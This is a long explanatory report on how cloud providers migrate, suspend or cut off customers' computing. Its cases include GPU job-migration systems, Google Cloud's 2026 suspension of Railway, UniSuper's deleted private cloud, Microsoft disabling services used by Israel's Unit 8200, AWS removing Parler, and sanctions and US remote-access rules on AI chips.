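Microsoft has also made moves between sites more practical. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated optical network that connects its newest AI data centres, in Atlanta and Wisconsin, with older ones. The network's stated purposes include the "dynamic allocation of diverse AI workloads" across the combined system. The announcement doesn't mention Singularity or Project Forge, or say whether running jobs move over the network.

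### Newer migration systems

Researchers have since cut the pause from minutes to seconds, mostly for smaller jobs or with help from the customer's own training software.

The most direct successors to Singularity also work without changes to the customer's code. NVIDIA has built checkpointing into its GPU driver, so a provider may no longer need its own device proxy. But *Foundry* (2026), a paper on starting AI models faster, points out that NVIDIA's version can't yet save memory that several processes share, so it can't be applied directly to models that run across several GPUs.

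PhoenixOS, a research system, intercepts GPU calls as Singularity does, but saves the job's state while the job keeps running. *Green Distributed AI Training* (Tomei, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) reports that PhoenixOS paused a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than a second.

*HetGPU* (2025) describes a system that can move a running job between chips from different manufacturers. In one test, it moved a job from an NVIDIA GPU to an AMD GPU and then to a Tenstorrent chip, with a total pause of 2.2 seconds. The job had only 2 GB of data and ran for about 30 seconds. In another test, the system moved the training of a small neural network from an NVIDIA GPU to an Intel one, and copying its 4 GB of data took three seconds. A provider could use such a system to move a customer's job to whatever chips it had spare, but the jobs in these tests were much smaller than a large training run.

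Restarting a larger job across many GPUs also takes time, even if the data arrives quickly. In *LiveR*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured a 127-second restart on 32 GPUs. Loading the checkpoint took 55 seconds, and starting and reconnecting the workers took 70.

Their system, LiveR, avoids most of this delay by preparing the new set of GPUs while the old one continues training. It sends the model's state directly over the network, then switches to the new GPUs between two training steps. Liu and colleagues found it 14 to 23 times faster than restarting from a checkpoint. At that rate, a 127-second restart would take about six to nine seconds.

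LiveR needs advance warning, but the two minutes' notice AWS gives Spot customers is enough. LiveR would therefore help customers whose checkpoints take longer than two minutes to save, if they can find replacement GPUs or continue on fewer. After a sudden crash, it has to restore the job from an ordinary checkpoint.

A provider may also want to move one customer's job for the benefit of others. *MonkeyTree* (Zabreyko, Wang and Ghobadi, 2026) presents a system that reduces congestion in shared GPU clusters by moving workers from the same job closer together. In a test on five machines with one GPU each, moving a worker took nine seconds. In a simulation of 1,024 GPUs, jobs finished 14% sooner on average than with the next best method.

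| System | What the test moved | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity | 8-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs | 141 seconds |
| PhoenixOS | 13-billion-parameter model | Under 1 second |
| HetGPU | 2 GB calculation, moved twice | 2.2 seconds in total |
| LiveR | Training jobs on up to 32 GPUs | Seconds |
| MonkeyTree | One worker in a five-GPU test cluster | 9 seconds |

These systems differ in how much control they give the provider. LiveR and MonkeyTree rely on the customer's training software. On a bare virtual machine, the customer would have to install or enable them, but a provider could build them into a managed service. PhoenixOS and NVIDIA's driver don't require the customer to change the training code.

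Another way to shorten the pause is to move less data, but then the platform has to examine the job more closely. *LooseLeaf* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for notebooks, which are documents where researchers write and run code one block at a time. While the user edits a block, the system analyses the code to find which variables it needs. It then copies only those variables to a GPU and takes the GPU back when the block has run. In tests with 72 simultaneous users, more than 95% of the blocks that needed a GPU started within a second. Unlike Singularity, LooseLeaf has to interpret the customer's code to know what to copy.

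The amount of data is still the main obstacle to moving the largest models. Tomei and colleagues calculate that 100 GB takes 86 seconds to cross a 10-gigabit-per-second link, and they put the full training state of a large language model at more than 10 terabytes. Sending 10 terabytes would take about two and a half hours over that link, or about 14 minutes over one ten times faster. LiveR could shorten the resulting pause by sending the state while training continues, but Liu and colleagues tested it within a single cluster.

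## Google Cloud's mistaken suspension of Railway in May 2026

On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud automatically suspended the account of Railway, a company that runs other companies' software. Google restored the account within about 20 minutes, but Railway's service was down for about eight hours. No executive appears to have singled Railway out, unlike when Microsoft decided to disable services used by an Israeli military unit.

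Railway was a large Google Cloud customer, spending about $2 million a month according to The Stack (2026). TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) reports that Railway has more than three million users, who run about 10 million services and databases on its platform. In March 2025 Railway moved its customers' workloads onto its own servers, but it left its main database and its API (the interface through which programs give it commands) on Google Cloud because it considered the risk acceptable. To meet growing demand, it also rented extra machines from Google and AWS in early 2026.

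### The night of the suspension

Railway's own account, *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), gives these times:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's alarms go off |
| 22:19 | Engineers find that Google has suspended the account |
| 22:22 | Railway files an urgent ticket and contacts its account manager at Google |
| 22:29 | Google restores access to the account, but machines and disks stay down |
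| 22:35 | Workloads outside Google Cloud start to become unreachable |
| 23:54 | All disks are ready |
| 01:30 | Machines on Google Cloud start to recover, and the network follows within minutes |
| 04:00 | Railway's dashboard and API work again |
| 06:14 | The outage is over, and Railway continues to monitor its systems |
| 07:58 | Railway closes the incident |

Khanduri and De Arkland also write that Google suspended the account at 22:20, but in their own timeline the alarms started at 22:10 and the engineers had found the cause by 22:19. If the suspension began when the alarms did, it lasted about 19 minutes, not the nine that TechRadar counted.

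Google restored access seven minutes after Railway contacted its account manager. A smaller customer without an account manager would probably have had to file an ordinary appeal and wait for an answer.

### Why restoring the account did not restore the service

When Google lifted the suspension, Railway could give commands again, but its machines were still stopped and its disks inaccessible. Disks, machines and networking each needed separate recovery. The disks took almost an hour and a half, and then Railway had to wait another hour and a half for Google's network. Khanduri and De Arkland were still waiting for Google to confirm whether it was at fault for the network delay.

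Railway then had to restart its own software in stages. It held back customers' queued updates so they would not all run at once and overload the system. The outage had also cleared stored login data, so Railway sent an unusual number of requests to GitHub, the service where many of its users keep their code. GitHub limited these requests, and some users could not log in.

The outage also affected programs on machines that Google did not control. Railway's edge proxies, the servers that receive requests from the internet, use a routing table to find the machine running each customer's program. The software that supplied this table ran on Google Cloud. The proxies kept temporary copies of the table, so programs on Railway's own hardware and on AWS stayed reachable at first. When the copies began to expire at 22:35, the proxies could not fetch new ones and answered requests with "not found"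 errors, although the programs were still running.

Railway had prepared for hardware failures by spreading its database and routing software over several of Google's zones. This didn't help because Railway used all the zones through the same account. Customers could not fetch their database backups while the dashboard and API were down, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026).

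Railway now plans to spread copies of its database across AWS and its own servers, so that the remaining copies can keep working if one provider becomes unavailable. It also wants to keep Google Cloud only as a backup. A company that trains a model on two clouds would have the same weakness if the software coordinating the job, or the only list of its checkpoints, depended on one account.

### Google's explanation

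InfoQ reported that Google had not publicly explained why it suspended Railway. The closest thing to an explanation comes from TechRadar, which doesn't name its source. It says Google had found a surge in abuse across many accounts, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users of suspicious activity and possible lock-outs.

Khanduri and De Arkland, by contrast, say Google contacted no individual customers before it acted. Both statements could be true if Google warned the accounts in which it saw suspicious activity and then suspended a larger group. Neither company has published evidence that would resolve the discrepancy.

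Hosting companies may be especially exposed to this kind of suspension. Google Cloud's terms prohibit cryptocurrency mining without written approval and require customers to stop their own users from doing it. Railway's users run whatever code they like, so one user who mined could put Railway's whole account in breach. Nothing published shows that this happened in May.

### The deletion of UniSuper's private cloud

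Two years earlier, Google Cloud had deleted a large part of the computer systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with about 647,000 members. That deletion also came without warning, but it had nothing to do with suspected abuse.

Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) attributes the deletion of UniSuper's private cloud, a group of machines reserved for that customer, to a parameter that Google's operators left blank. They set up the private cloud with an internal tool in early 2023, and the system filled in the blank with a fixed term of one year. When the year ended, the system deleted the private cloud. Google normally warns customers before a deletion they have requested, but UniSuper had not requested this one, so it received no warning.

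UniSuper's outage began on 29 April, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). UniSuper's *Outage update* (2024) shows that members could log in again on 9 May and that all member services were back on 15 May, 16 days after the outage began. UniSuper's *What we have learned from our systems outage* (2025) reports that full restoration took 14 days but doesn't give a start date. It adds that an independent audit traced the outage to the provider's error and that no member data was lost.

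Accounts differ on how much the outside backup mattered. In a joint statement with Google, UniSuper (2024) said that it had kept duplicates inside its private cloud in two geographies, that one deletion removed both, and that backups with another provider minimised the loss of data. The Pragmatic Engineer concluded that UniSuper would otherwise have lost everything it stored with Google. But Google's later report says that the deletion affected one region, and that backups in Google's storage service in the same region survived and helped with the recovery. The outside backup was therefore valuable, but probably not the only surviving copy.

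Suspension blocks a customer's access to data without destroying it, but it can look like deletion at first. Railway's resources seemed to have gone until Google explained that the suspension had made them invisible (Sharwood, 2026, *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage*). Railway could restart from its existing disks and was back within hours, while UniSuper had to rebuild hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications.

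A long suspension can also end in deletion. After the nine-month limit, Google Cloud takes about 30 days to delete most of a suspended project, but it deletes some resources much sooner, including those in its main storage service, where many customers would keep their checkpoints.

Google said after the UniSuper incident that it protects customers with delayed deletion, advance notice and human review, "as appropriate". Delayed deletion may explain why Railway lost no disks. Railway says it got no advance notice, and there is no sign that a person reviewed the decision to suspend it first.

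### What the contracts allow

Google Cloud's standard terms require Google to notify a customer of an ordinary breach of its acceptable use policy, and let Google suspend the account only if the customer hasn't fixed the problem within 24 hours.

However, Google may suspend an account immediately in any of these cases:

- It reasonably believes that it has to protect its services or other customers.
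- It suspects that an outsider has gained access to the account.
- It reasonably believes that the law requires an immediate suspension.
- The customer has broken certain restrictions, such as the bans on unapproved mining and on getting around usage limits.

Automated systems often look for cryptocurrency mining and hijacked accounts, and neither falls under the 24-hour rule. If TechRadar's explanation is right, Google could therefore argue that it owed Railway no warning, even though the suspension was a mistake. The contract requires only that Google reasonably believed the suspension was necessary.

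These clauses date from before October 2025, when Google Cloud revised the suspension section to include Workspace, its office software. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* summarizes the newer text and still includes the 24-hour rule. Customers with a negotiated contract follow that instead, and Railway may have had one.

Google has widened its powers since the Railway incident. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), terms from September 2026 let Google suspend a customer who pays by bank transfer or another delayed method if it reasonably expects not to be paid, even before any payment is late. Google may also end the agreement at once if it decides that the customer cannot fix a serious breach, whereas customers previously had 30 days to try.

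Google promises to lift an immediate suspension once its cause is resolved, and to explain the reason if the customer asks and the law allows it. Customers can appeal, and Google's support page says they usually get an answer within two business days. The process doesn't always work that well. agwa.name's *Google suspended SSLMate's cloud account again* describes how the owner of SSLMate, a small internet security company, appealed on a Friday and received an automated notice of a full suspension on Sunday. Google restored access without explanation on Monday, shortly after his post reached the front page of the technology forum Hacker News.

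Google's terms also say that it may review a customer's applications, data and projects when it investigates a possible policy breach. A mistaken suspicion could therefore expose a company's training data or model to Google, as well as stop its job.

AWS has broader power to suspend customers. It may suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice, so the customer has no fixed period to correct a problem first. According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, the grounds for suspension include security risks, legal liability, possible fraud, harm to other customers, missed payments and any breach of the agreement.

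In 2025, Microsoft's standard terms for its online services promised reasonable notice of a suspension unless Microsoft believed it had to act immediately, and they limited any suspension to what was reasonably necessary. This protects customers more than the AWS wording does, although Microsoft still decides what is necessary and when it must act immediately.

Customers can expect little compensation for a mistaken suspension. A clause that ConductAtlas quotes from the AWS agreement rules out service credits "for any period of suspension", with no exception for mistakes. Google's suspension clauses don't mention compensation. A customer could try to claim the usual credit for missed uptime, but that would not cover lost business.

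### A training job in its second week

Suppose the example company had booked its 64 GPUs on Google Cloud, and an automated system suspended its account on a Friday evening, after eight of the 14 days. The company would have used 12,288 GPU-hours, with 9,216 left.

If Google corrected the mistake and the job was running again after eight hours, the company would lose 512 GPU-hours of its reservation, plus up to 64 GPU-hours of training done since the last hourly checkpoint. It could probably still finish the run with a short extension, if Google had the capacity.

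Waiting for an ordinary appeal would do much more damage. Two business days from Friday evening end on Tuesday evening, and in those four days the company would lose 6,144 GPU-hours. That is two thirds of what it had left, so it would need a second booking to finish the run.

The company might try to continue with another provider, but it would need its latest checkpoint. Google locks users out of a suspended project, and AWS may suspend access to everything, including storage, whereas Azure keeps storage readable. Even if a provider keeps the checkpoint for nine months before deleting it, that doesn't help much when the company needs it the same week.

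The safest precaution is to copy checkpoints regularly to a second provider. A daily copy is feasible, since even 10 terabytes takes a few hours to send over a fast link. The company would then lose at most a little over a day of training, or about 1,700 GPU-hours, plus the time needed to find new GPUs. It must also keep the copy's decryption key, its passwords and its training code outside the first provider, because it would lose access to anything stored only there during a suspension.

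The company should also give its project more than one owner. Google sometimes disables a person's entire Google account, including email and photos. If that person is the only owner of a cloud project, the project is suspended too. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google admitted in November 2026 that its anti-hijacking systems had wrongly suspended a developer's personal account. That case did not involve a cloud project, but the same error could stop a training run if the suspended developer were the project's only owner.

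### The case for fast automated suspension

The argument for acting quickly is that a thief with a stolen account can do expensive damage within hours. An attacker later broke into Railway's own systems, on 20 October 2026, six and a half hours before its engineers noticed, according to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026). The attacker decrypted customers' variables (settings that often contain passwords and keys) in up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Stolen AI keys and cloud credentials led to about $740,000 of unauthorised AI use, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*.

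Speed also matters to the provider, since stolen machines take up capacity it could sell and may be used to attack other customers. Google has also taken on some of the financial risk by offering in 2023 to reimburse customers of its premium security service for up to $1 million of unauthorised mining (Weiss, 2023). When an attack spreads over many accounts, a person cannot check each one before the costs mount, so some automation is unavoidable.

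This is a good reason to stop suspicious activity quickly, but a weaker reason to shut down a whole account. The provider can disable a stolen AI key, or stop new machines being used for mining and block further launches. Google's terms allow it to suspend part of a customer's services rather than all of them, and Google Cloud says it tries to avoid disrupting critical work when it intervenes. A partial suspension would have left Railway's database and routing software running during an investigation.

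Narrow measures can fail if the attacker has an administrator's credentials and can create new keys. A full suspension may then be the only safe choice, especially for a large customer, whose account can usually rent more machines and is therefore more dangerous under an attacker's control. But a large customer is also easier to reach. Railway had an account manager at Google, and a phone call before the suspension might have prevented the outage.

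A full suspension can delay the repair of a hijacked account. In *Project Suspended for "Hijacked Resources"*, a post on Google's developer forum, one customer says it was ready to replace its keys and delete any machines the intruder had created, but couldn't because the suspension had locked it out of the project.

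## Microsoft's decision to disable services used by an Israeli military unit

On 25 September 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. Seven weeks earlier, journalists had reported that the unit kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft had outside lawyers investigate for almost six weeks before it chose which services to disable, and by then the customer had anticipated the decision. By contrast, Google had suspended Railway's whole account automatically, by mistake and without warning.

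### The reporting and Microsoft's two reviews

The customer was Unit 8200, roughly Israel's counterpart to the US National Security Agency. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, part of a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, traces the project to a meeting in late 2021 between the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The reporters interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents. According to these sources, engineers from Microsoft and the unit built a separate, customised area of Azure for the unit. It had room for the calls of millions of people, compared with tens of thousands of suspects on the unit's own servers.

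Three Israeli intelligence sources told the reporters that the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians and that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft later found.

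In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) reported that, in a first review, it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. After the joint investigation appeared on 6 August, Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, because the new allegations were more precise.

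This time the review found evidence for parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, reported these findings in a message to employees that the company also published, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). He wrote that the company's standard terms prohibit the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, but he did not quote a clause or say that the ministry had broken the terms. However, Fabian's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* cites a Guardian report that Microsoft had privately told Israeli officials a week earlier that the unit had violated the terms.

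### Investigating a customer without reading its data

Microsoft's investigators did not listen to the recordings. Smith says the company never accessed the ministry's content, and Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, says the same of Covington and its technical consultants. They worked from Microsoft's business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages.

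Billing records show how much storage a customer rents, in which region, and which AI services it pays for, but not whether its files contain phone calls or payroll records. Microsoft presumably had much the same usage figures in May, when it found no breach. By September it also had the journalists' description of what the files were. Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting and acknowledged that some of the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

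Some of Microsoft's employees may have known more than the billing records showed. One internal document describes daily contact between the company and the unit. According to an intelligence source quoted by +972 Magazine, the unit told executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary that it was running out of server space and that the data consisted of audio files. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," the source said. Microsoft denies that its leadership knew of or supported the project. If the source is right, though, the most useful evidence was what the customer had told employees.

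Microsoft could have settled the question faster by opening the files, if it had a way to decrypt them. But that would have broken its promise to the ministry and given other customers reason to worry that an accusation could expose their data. Google's terms allow it to review a customer's data when it investigates a possible breach. A provider that has made its customers' data unreadable to itself can only investigate without reading it, as Microsoft did.

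This restraint leaves less certainty about how the services were used. Microsoft says it gave the ministry an opportunity to show that its use complied with the terms, which in effect put the burden of proof on the customer. The final report doesn't say whether this opportunity came before or after Microsoft disabled the services, or how the ministry responded.

Microsoft also had no records to examine in some areas. It says it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers or what the ministry does in its government cloud, which other companies provide.

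A provider that investigated the example company in this way would see that it had rented 64 GPUs for two weeks and stored some large files, but not what the model was for. If that purpose violated the terms, the provider would probably find out only from an employee, a journalist or the finished product.

### What stopped and what continued

Azure groups a customer's resources into subscriptions, and Microsoft can disable one while the others keep running. Smith said the company had disabled "specified" subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services, but did not publish a list. According to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*, the block covered several of the ministry's accounts. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) reports that the unit lost access to Microsoft's large-scale data processing, including AI analysis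 tools. Because the unit had its own area in Azure, Microsoft could probably cut it off without disrupting the rest of the military.

Most of Microsoft's relationship with the ministry continued. Microsoft's final report says the company still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI services such as translation, and still helps the Israeli government defend its networks. A critic quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) objected that Microsoft had disabled only "a small subset of services to only one unit".

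The suspension's narrow scope is consistent with Microsoft's standard terms, which limit a suspension to what is reasonably necessary. It spared uses that nobody had complained about. But according to +972 Magazine, dozens of Israeli army units have bought cloud services from Microsoft. If one of them stored the same recordings under a subscription that still worked, the billing records would again show only that its storage had grown. Neither Smith's message nor the final report explains how Microsoft would notice this.

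### Where the recordings went

Accounts of how much data the unit had on Azure differ, partly because they measure different things. The leaked documents suggest that Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. +972 Magazine and The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* say it is unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* puts the surveillance programme's data at up to 8,000 terabytes. Both numbers could be right if the rest belonged to other parts of the military. The 8,000-terabyte figure is the better estimate for the recordings, though it is an upper limit.

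+972 Magazine equates the 11,500 terabytes with about 200 million hours of audio. That is 128 kilobits per second, about the rate for an uncompressed phone call with each speaker on a separate track. Compressed recordings would take much less space, so the 200 million hours figure gives a sense of scale and is not a count of what the unit recorded.

Ynet reports that the unit hastily moved the data out of the Netherlands, possibly to AWS, after the August articles. Neither the military nor Amazon responded to Ynet's questions. Israeli military officials told reporters that the unit had backed up its data before Microsoft cut off access and had lost nothing.

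Such a move was feasible. The press coverage that led Microsoft to act also warned the unit, starting 50 days before Microsoft's announcement. Sending 8,000 terabytes in 50 days takes an average of about 15 gigabits per second, which a large organisation can arrange. If the unit had started only when Microsoft told it about the violation, a week before the announcement, it would have needed more than 100 gigabits per second.

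A US court case has since cast doubt on the claim that nothing was lost. Prosecutors accuse Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza, of taking part in the attack of 7 October 2023. According to The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, published in October 2026, Israel's security service, the Shin Bet, collected 50 recordings from his phone lines and gave six to the FBI. A Shin Bet representative told the FBI in writing that Israeli authorities had been unable to access the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. Al-Muhtadi has asked the court to halt authentication of the six copies. The Yeshiva World knew of no ruling on his request.

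The two claims could both be true. The unit may have backed up what it needed for its own work and missed these files, or it may have kept copies that don't count as originals in court. It is also unclear whether the originals still exist. Microsoft normally deletes the contents of a disabled subscription within 90 days but hasn't said whether it did so here.

### How well suspension stops a use

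Microsoft stopped the unit from using Azure for its recordings, but there is no good evidence that this stopped the surveillance. Microsoft's final report mentions press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor. Israel Hayom predicted that the switch would take time and technical effort and might temporarily make intelligence analysis less efficient, but would not paralyse the unit. Military officials said operations were not harmed at all, though they would have had reason to say so even if it were untrue.

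The cut-off did less harm because the unit had alternatives. Sariel had turned to Microsoft because the military's servers could not hold so many calls, but the army was already storing other data with AWS, and one source told +972 Magazine that buying servers would have been much cheaper than moving to Azure. The unit also had money to spend, so it mostly lost time and any tools it had built specifically for Azure.

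AI developers would find it even easier to leave, because their checkpoints are far smaller than the unit's archive. The example company would have more trouble finding another 64 GPUs than moving its checkpoints. A provider that wanted to end a training run permanently would therefore have to act without warning and block access to the stored checkpoints as well as the machines. If it did this to the wrong customer, it would cause the kind of damage that Railway suffered.

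### Amazon's removal of Parler

Amazon gave much less warning when it cut off Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend its account at the end of the next day. AWS said that over the previous weeks it had reported 98 posts that encouraged violence, and that Parler had no effective way of removing such posts.

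Parler sued in the federal court in Seattle and asked for an order restoring its service. It argued that its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach before AWS could end the agreement. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused the order on 21 January, in *Parler v. Amazon Web Services*. She cited another clause that let AWS end the agreement immediately whenever it had grounds to suspend the customer. Parler had not denied that it was breaking the terms at the time, so she found that it was unlikely to win its contract claim. She also rejected the idea that the public interest favoured making AWS host violent content.

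The judge's decision was preliminary, and Parler dropped the federal case in March, before a final judgment. The decision still shows that a 30-day period gives a customer little protection when the same contract also lets the provider act immediately. A customer in Parler's position would have to show that it had complied with terms that AWS wrote.

AWS's investigation was easier than Microsoft's because Parler users' posts were public. Parler's suspension also had a larger effect. AWS offered to preserve Parler's data, but the site was offline for about five weeks because Parler struggled to find another company willing to host it. Unit 8200 had weeks to prepare and, according to the press reports, a large provider to move to.

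### Who should decide

Rights groups welcomed Microsoft's decision but wanted more. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called it a positive step but complained that Google and Amazon had not replied substantively to its letters about the companies' human rights promises. Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft still supplied the ministry with other products, including for military purposes. Amnesty researcher Matt Mahmoudi told SiliconANGLE that other companies supplying Israel should treat the decision as a "wake-up call".

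An Israeli security official called the decision unilateral. Israel Hayom wrote that it strengthened Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's argument that the country should become self-sufficient in security industries. Israel's Justice Ministry had warned in 2022 that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Microsoft acted under its own terms, without any such order.

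*Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) discusses whether a company should have this power. Berger, a legal researcher at Stanford and a former clerk at Israel's Supreme Court, argues that security agencies under pressure after an attack won't restrain themselves, and that courts tend to defer to them in wartime. That can leave the provider as the only outside body able to refuse. But he doubts that companies are well placed to judge which surveillance is justified. He also asks whether Microsoft, if it objects to the surveillance itself, should worry about a government's use of Word, Excel or Windows too.

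Microsoft withdrew services that stored and analysed the recordings on its own machines, but did not withdraw general software. This distinction is workable because Microsoft can switch off a subscription but can't see what customers do with software on their own servers. It also means that what customers may do depends partly on whether they use Microsoft's machines or their own.

Berger also warns that a company holding a security agency's data should be extremely cautious about cutting off access. If such cut-offs become common, governments may avoid private providers, especially foreign ones. He suggests that companies publish clear policies in advance and that US lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say. Clear policies would help any customer. A government veto is riskier because it could keep a provider working for an abusive agency that the government supports.

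Commercial interests also influence these decisions. Microsoft estimated in 2023 that the partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Employees and protesters pressed the company in the other direction. So did a group of 60 investors with a combined stake of only $80 million, who asked in July 2025 for a review of how Microsoft monitors customers' misuse of AI. A customer whose conduct attracts less publicity might never face a second review.

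### What followed in 2026

In December 2025 Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal to assess how well the company's human rights checks worked, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). Microsoft published its final report in June 2026. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September 2025, and Microsoft announced neither the return of the disabled services nor any further cut-offs in the report.

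It does commit Microsoft to several changes in how it deals with such customers:

- Microsoft will examine national security contracts more thoroughly before it signs them.
- It will periodically review its use policies and how they apply when circumstances change, for instance in a conflict.
- It will look again at how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States.
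- Employees will get more guidance on the policies, and they can already report concerns anonymously through a new internal channel.

The change on security clearances may matter more than it seems to, because an employee whose clearance forbids discussing a customer's project might be unable to tell head office that the project breaks Microsoft's terms. Microsoft doesn't say what prompted the change. The new reporting channel could also help, since employees may know things that billing records don't show.

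Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use* describes the periodic reviews as a way to ensure that customers comply, but Microsoft itself promises only to review the policies and their application. The article mentions no new technical means of detecting misuse. It says the changes should make Microsoft more predictable for customers, but it mentions no minimum notice for a suspension and no appeal to anyone outside the company.

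The campaign against the remaining contracts has continued. Protesters set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters in August 2025, and a year later the organisers were still demanding that the company cut its ties with the Israeli military (KIRO 7, *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026).

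## Cut-offs required by governments: sanctions and the US remote-access rule

Microsoft cut off the Israeli unit under Microsoft's own terms, but governments can also require a cut-off. This power is separate from the power to order a provider to hand over data. Sanctions forbid companies to do business with named people or organisations, while export controls restrict who may receive certain technology. The provider carries out the cut-off with its ordinary commands, but it often has to decide for itself what the law covers. Two disputes over Microsoft email in 2025 show how much can depend on the provider's interpretation.

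### Nayara Energy and the International Criminal Court

The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of Nayara Energy, which runs one of India's largest oil refineries. On 18 July 2025, the European Union put Nayara on its sanctions list. Four days later, Nayara's staff lost access to their Microsoft email and Teams accounts. Nayara announced on 28 July that it was suing Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the court ruled.

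Neither company disputes these events, but whether the law required the interruption remains contested. In its statement on the lawsuit, Nayara said that Microsoft had acted without notice, on its own interpretation of the EU's sanctions, and had blocked access to data and software under licences that Nayara had paid for. It also argued that no US or Indian law required Microsoft to do this. Microsoft said little in public beyond confirming that it had restored the services and was talking to the EU about keeping them running.

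EU sanctions apply to companies incorporated in the EU and to any business done there. Microsoft is American and Nayara is Indian, but Microsoft has large European subsidiaries, so whether the sanctions covered its service to Nayara may depend on which subsidiary supplied it and from where. No court decided this, because the case ended once Microsoft restored the services. Nayara was still on the EU's list then, so Microsoft had either concluded that the sanctions allowed the service or found a permitted way to supply it.

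A provider that is unsure whether sanctions apply has a financial reason to suspend the service before clarifying the law, because breaking sanctions can lead to heavy fines, while a wrongful suspension usually costs the provider little.

What happened at the International Criminal Court in The Hague is harder to establish. In February 2025, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders, the US imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. American companies need government permission to provide services to a sanctioned person. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

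Khan lost his Microsoft email after the US sanctioned him, but it is disputed who disconnected him. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in June that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, but it did not say who disconnected him.

Smith's statement and the Associated Press report could both be true if Microsoft disabled one account and left the rest of the court's service running. The court's own administrators may instead have removed the account to protect everyone else's access. Khan would have seen the same thing in either case. The court evidently considered the risk serious. The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in October 2025 that the court was replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company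 owned by the German government.

### How the US rule reaches rented chips

Sanctions apply to named targets, but the US remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers a whole class of customers and directly concerns AI.

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In November 2023 it began requiring a licence for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries too. That requirement still stood in May 2026, according to *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls.

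Renting the same chips did not require a licence. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to January 2009, when the bureau concluded that its regulations did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud, a view it confirmed in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy chips for a data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent chips in someone else's data centre. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China.

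Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. These embargoes cover more than 20 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. US export law treats a supplier as knowing something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement simply by not asking who will use the computing power.

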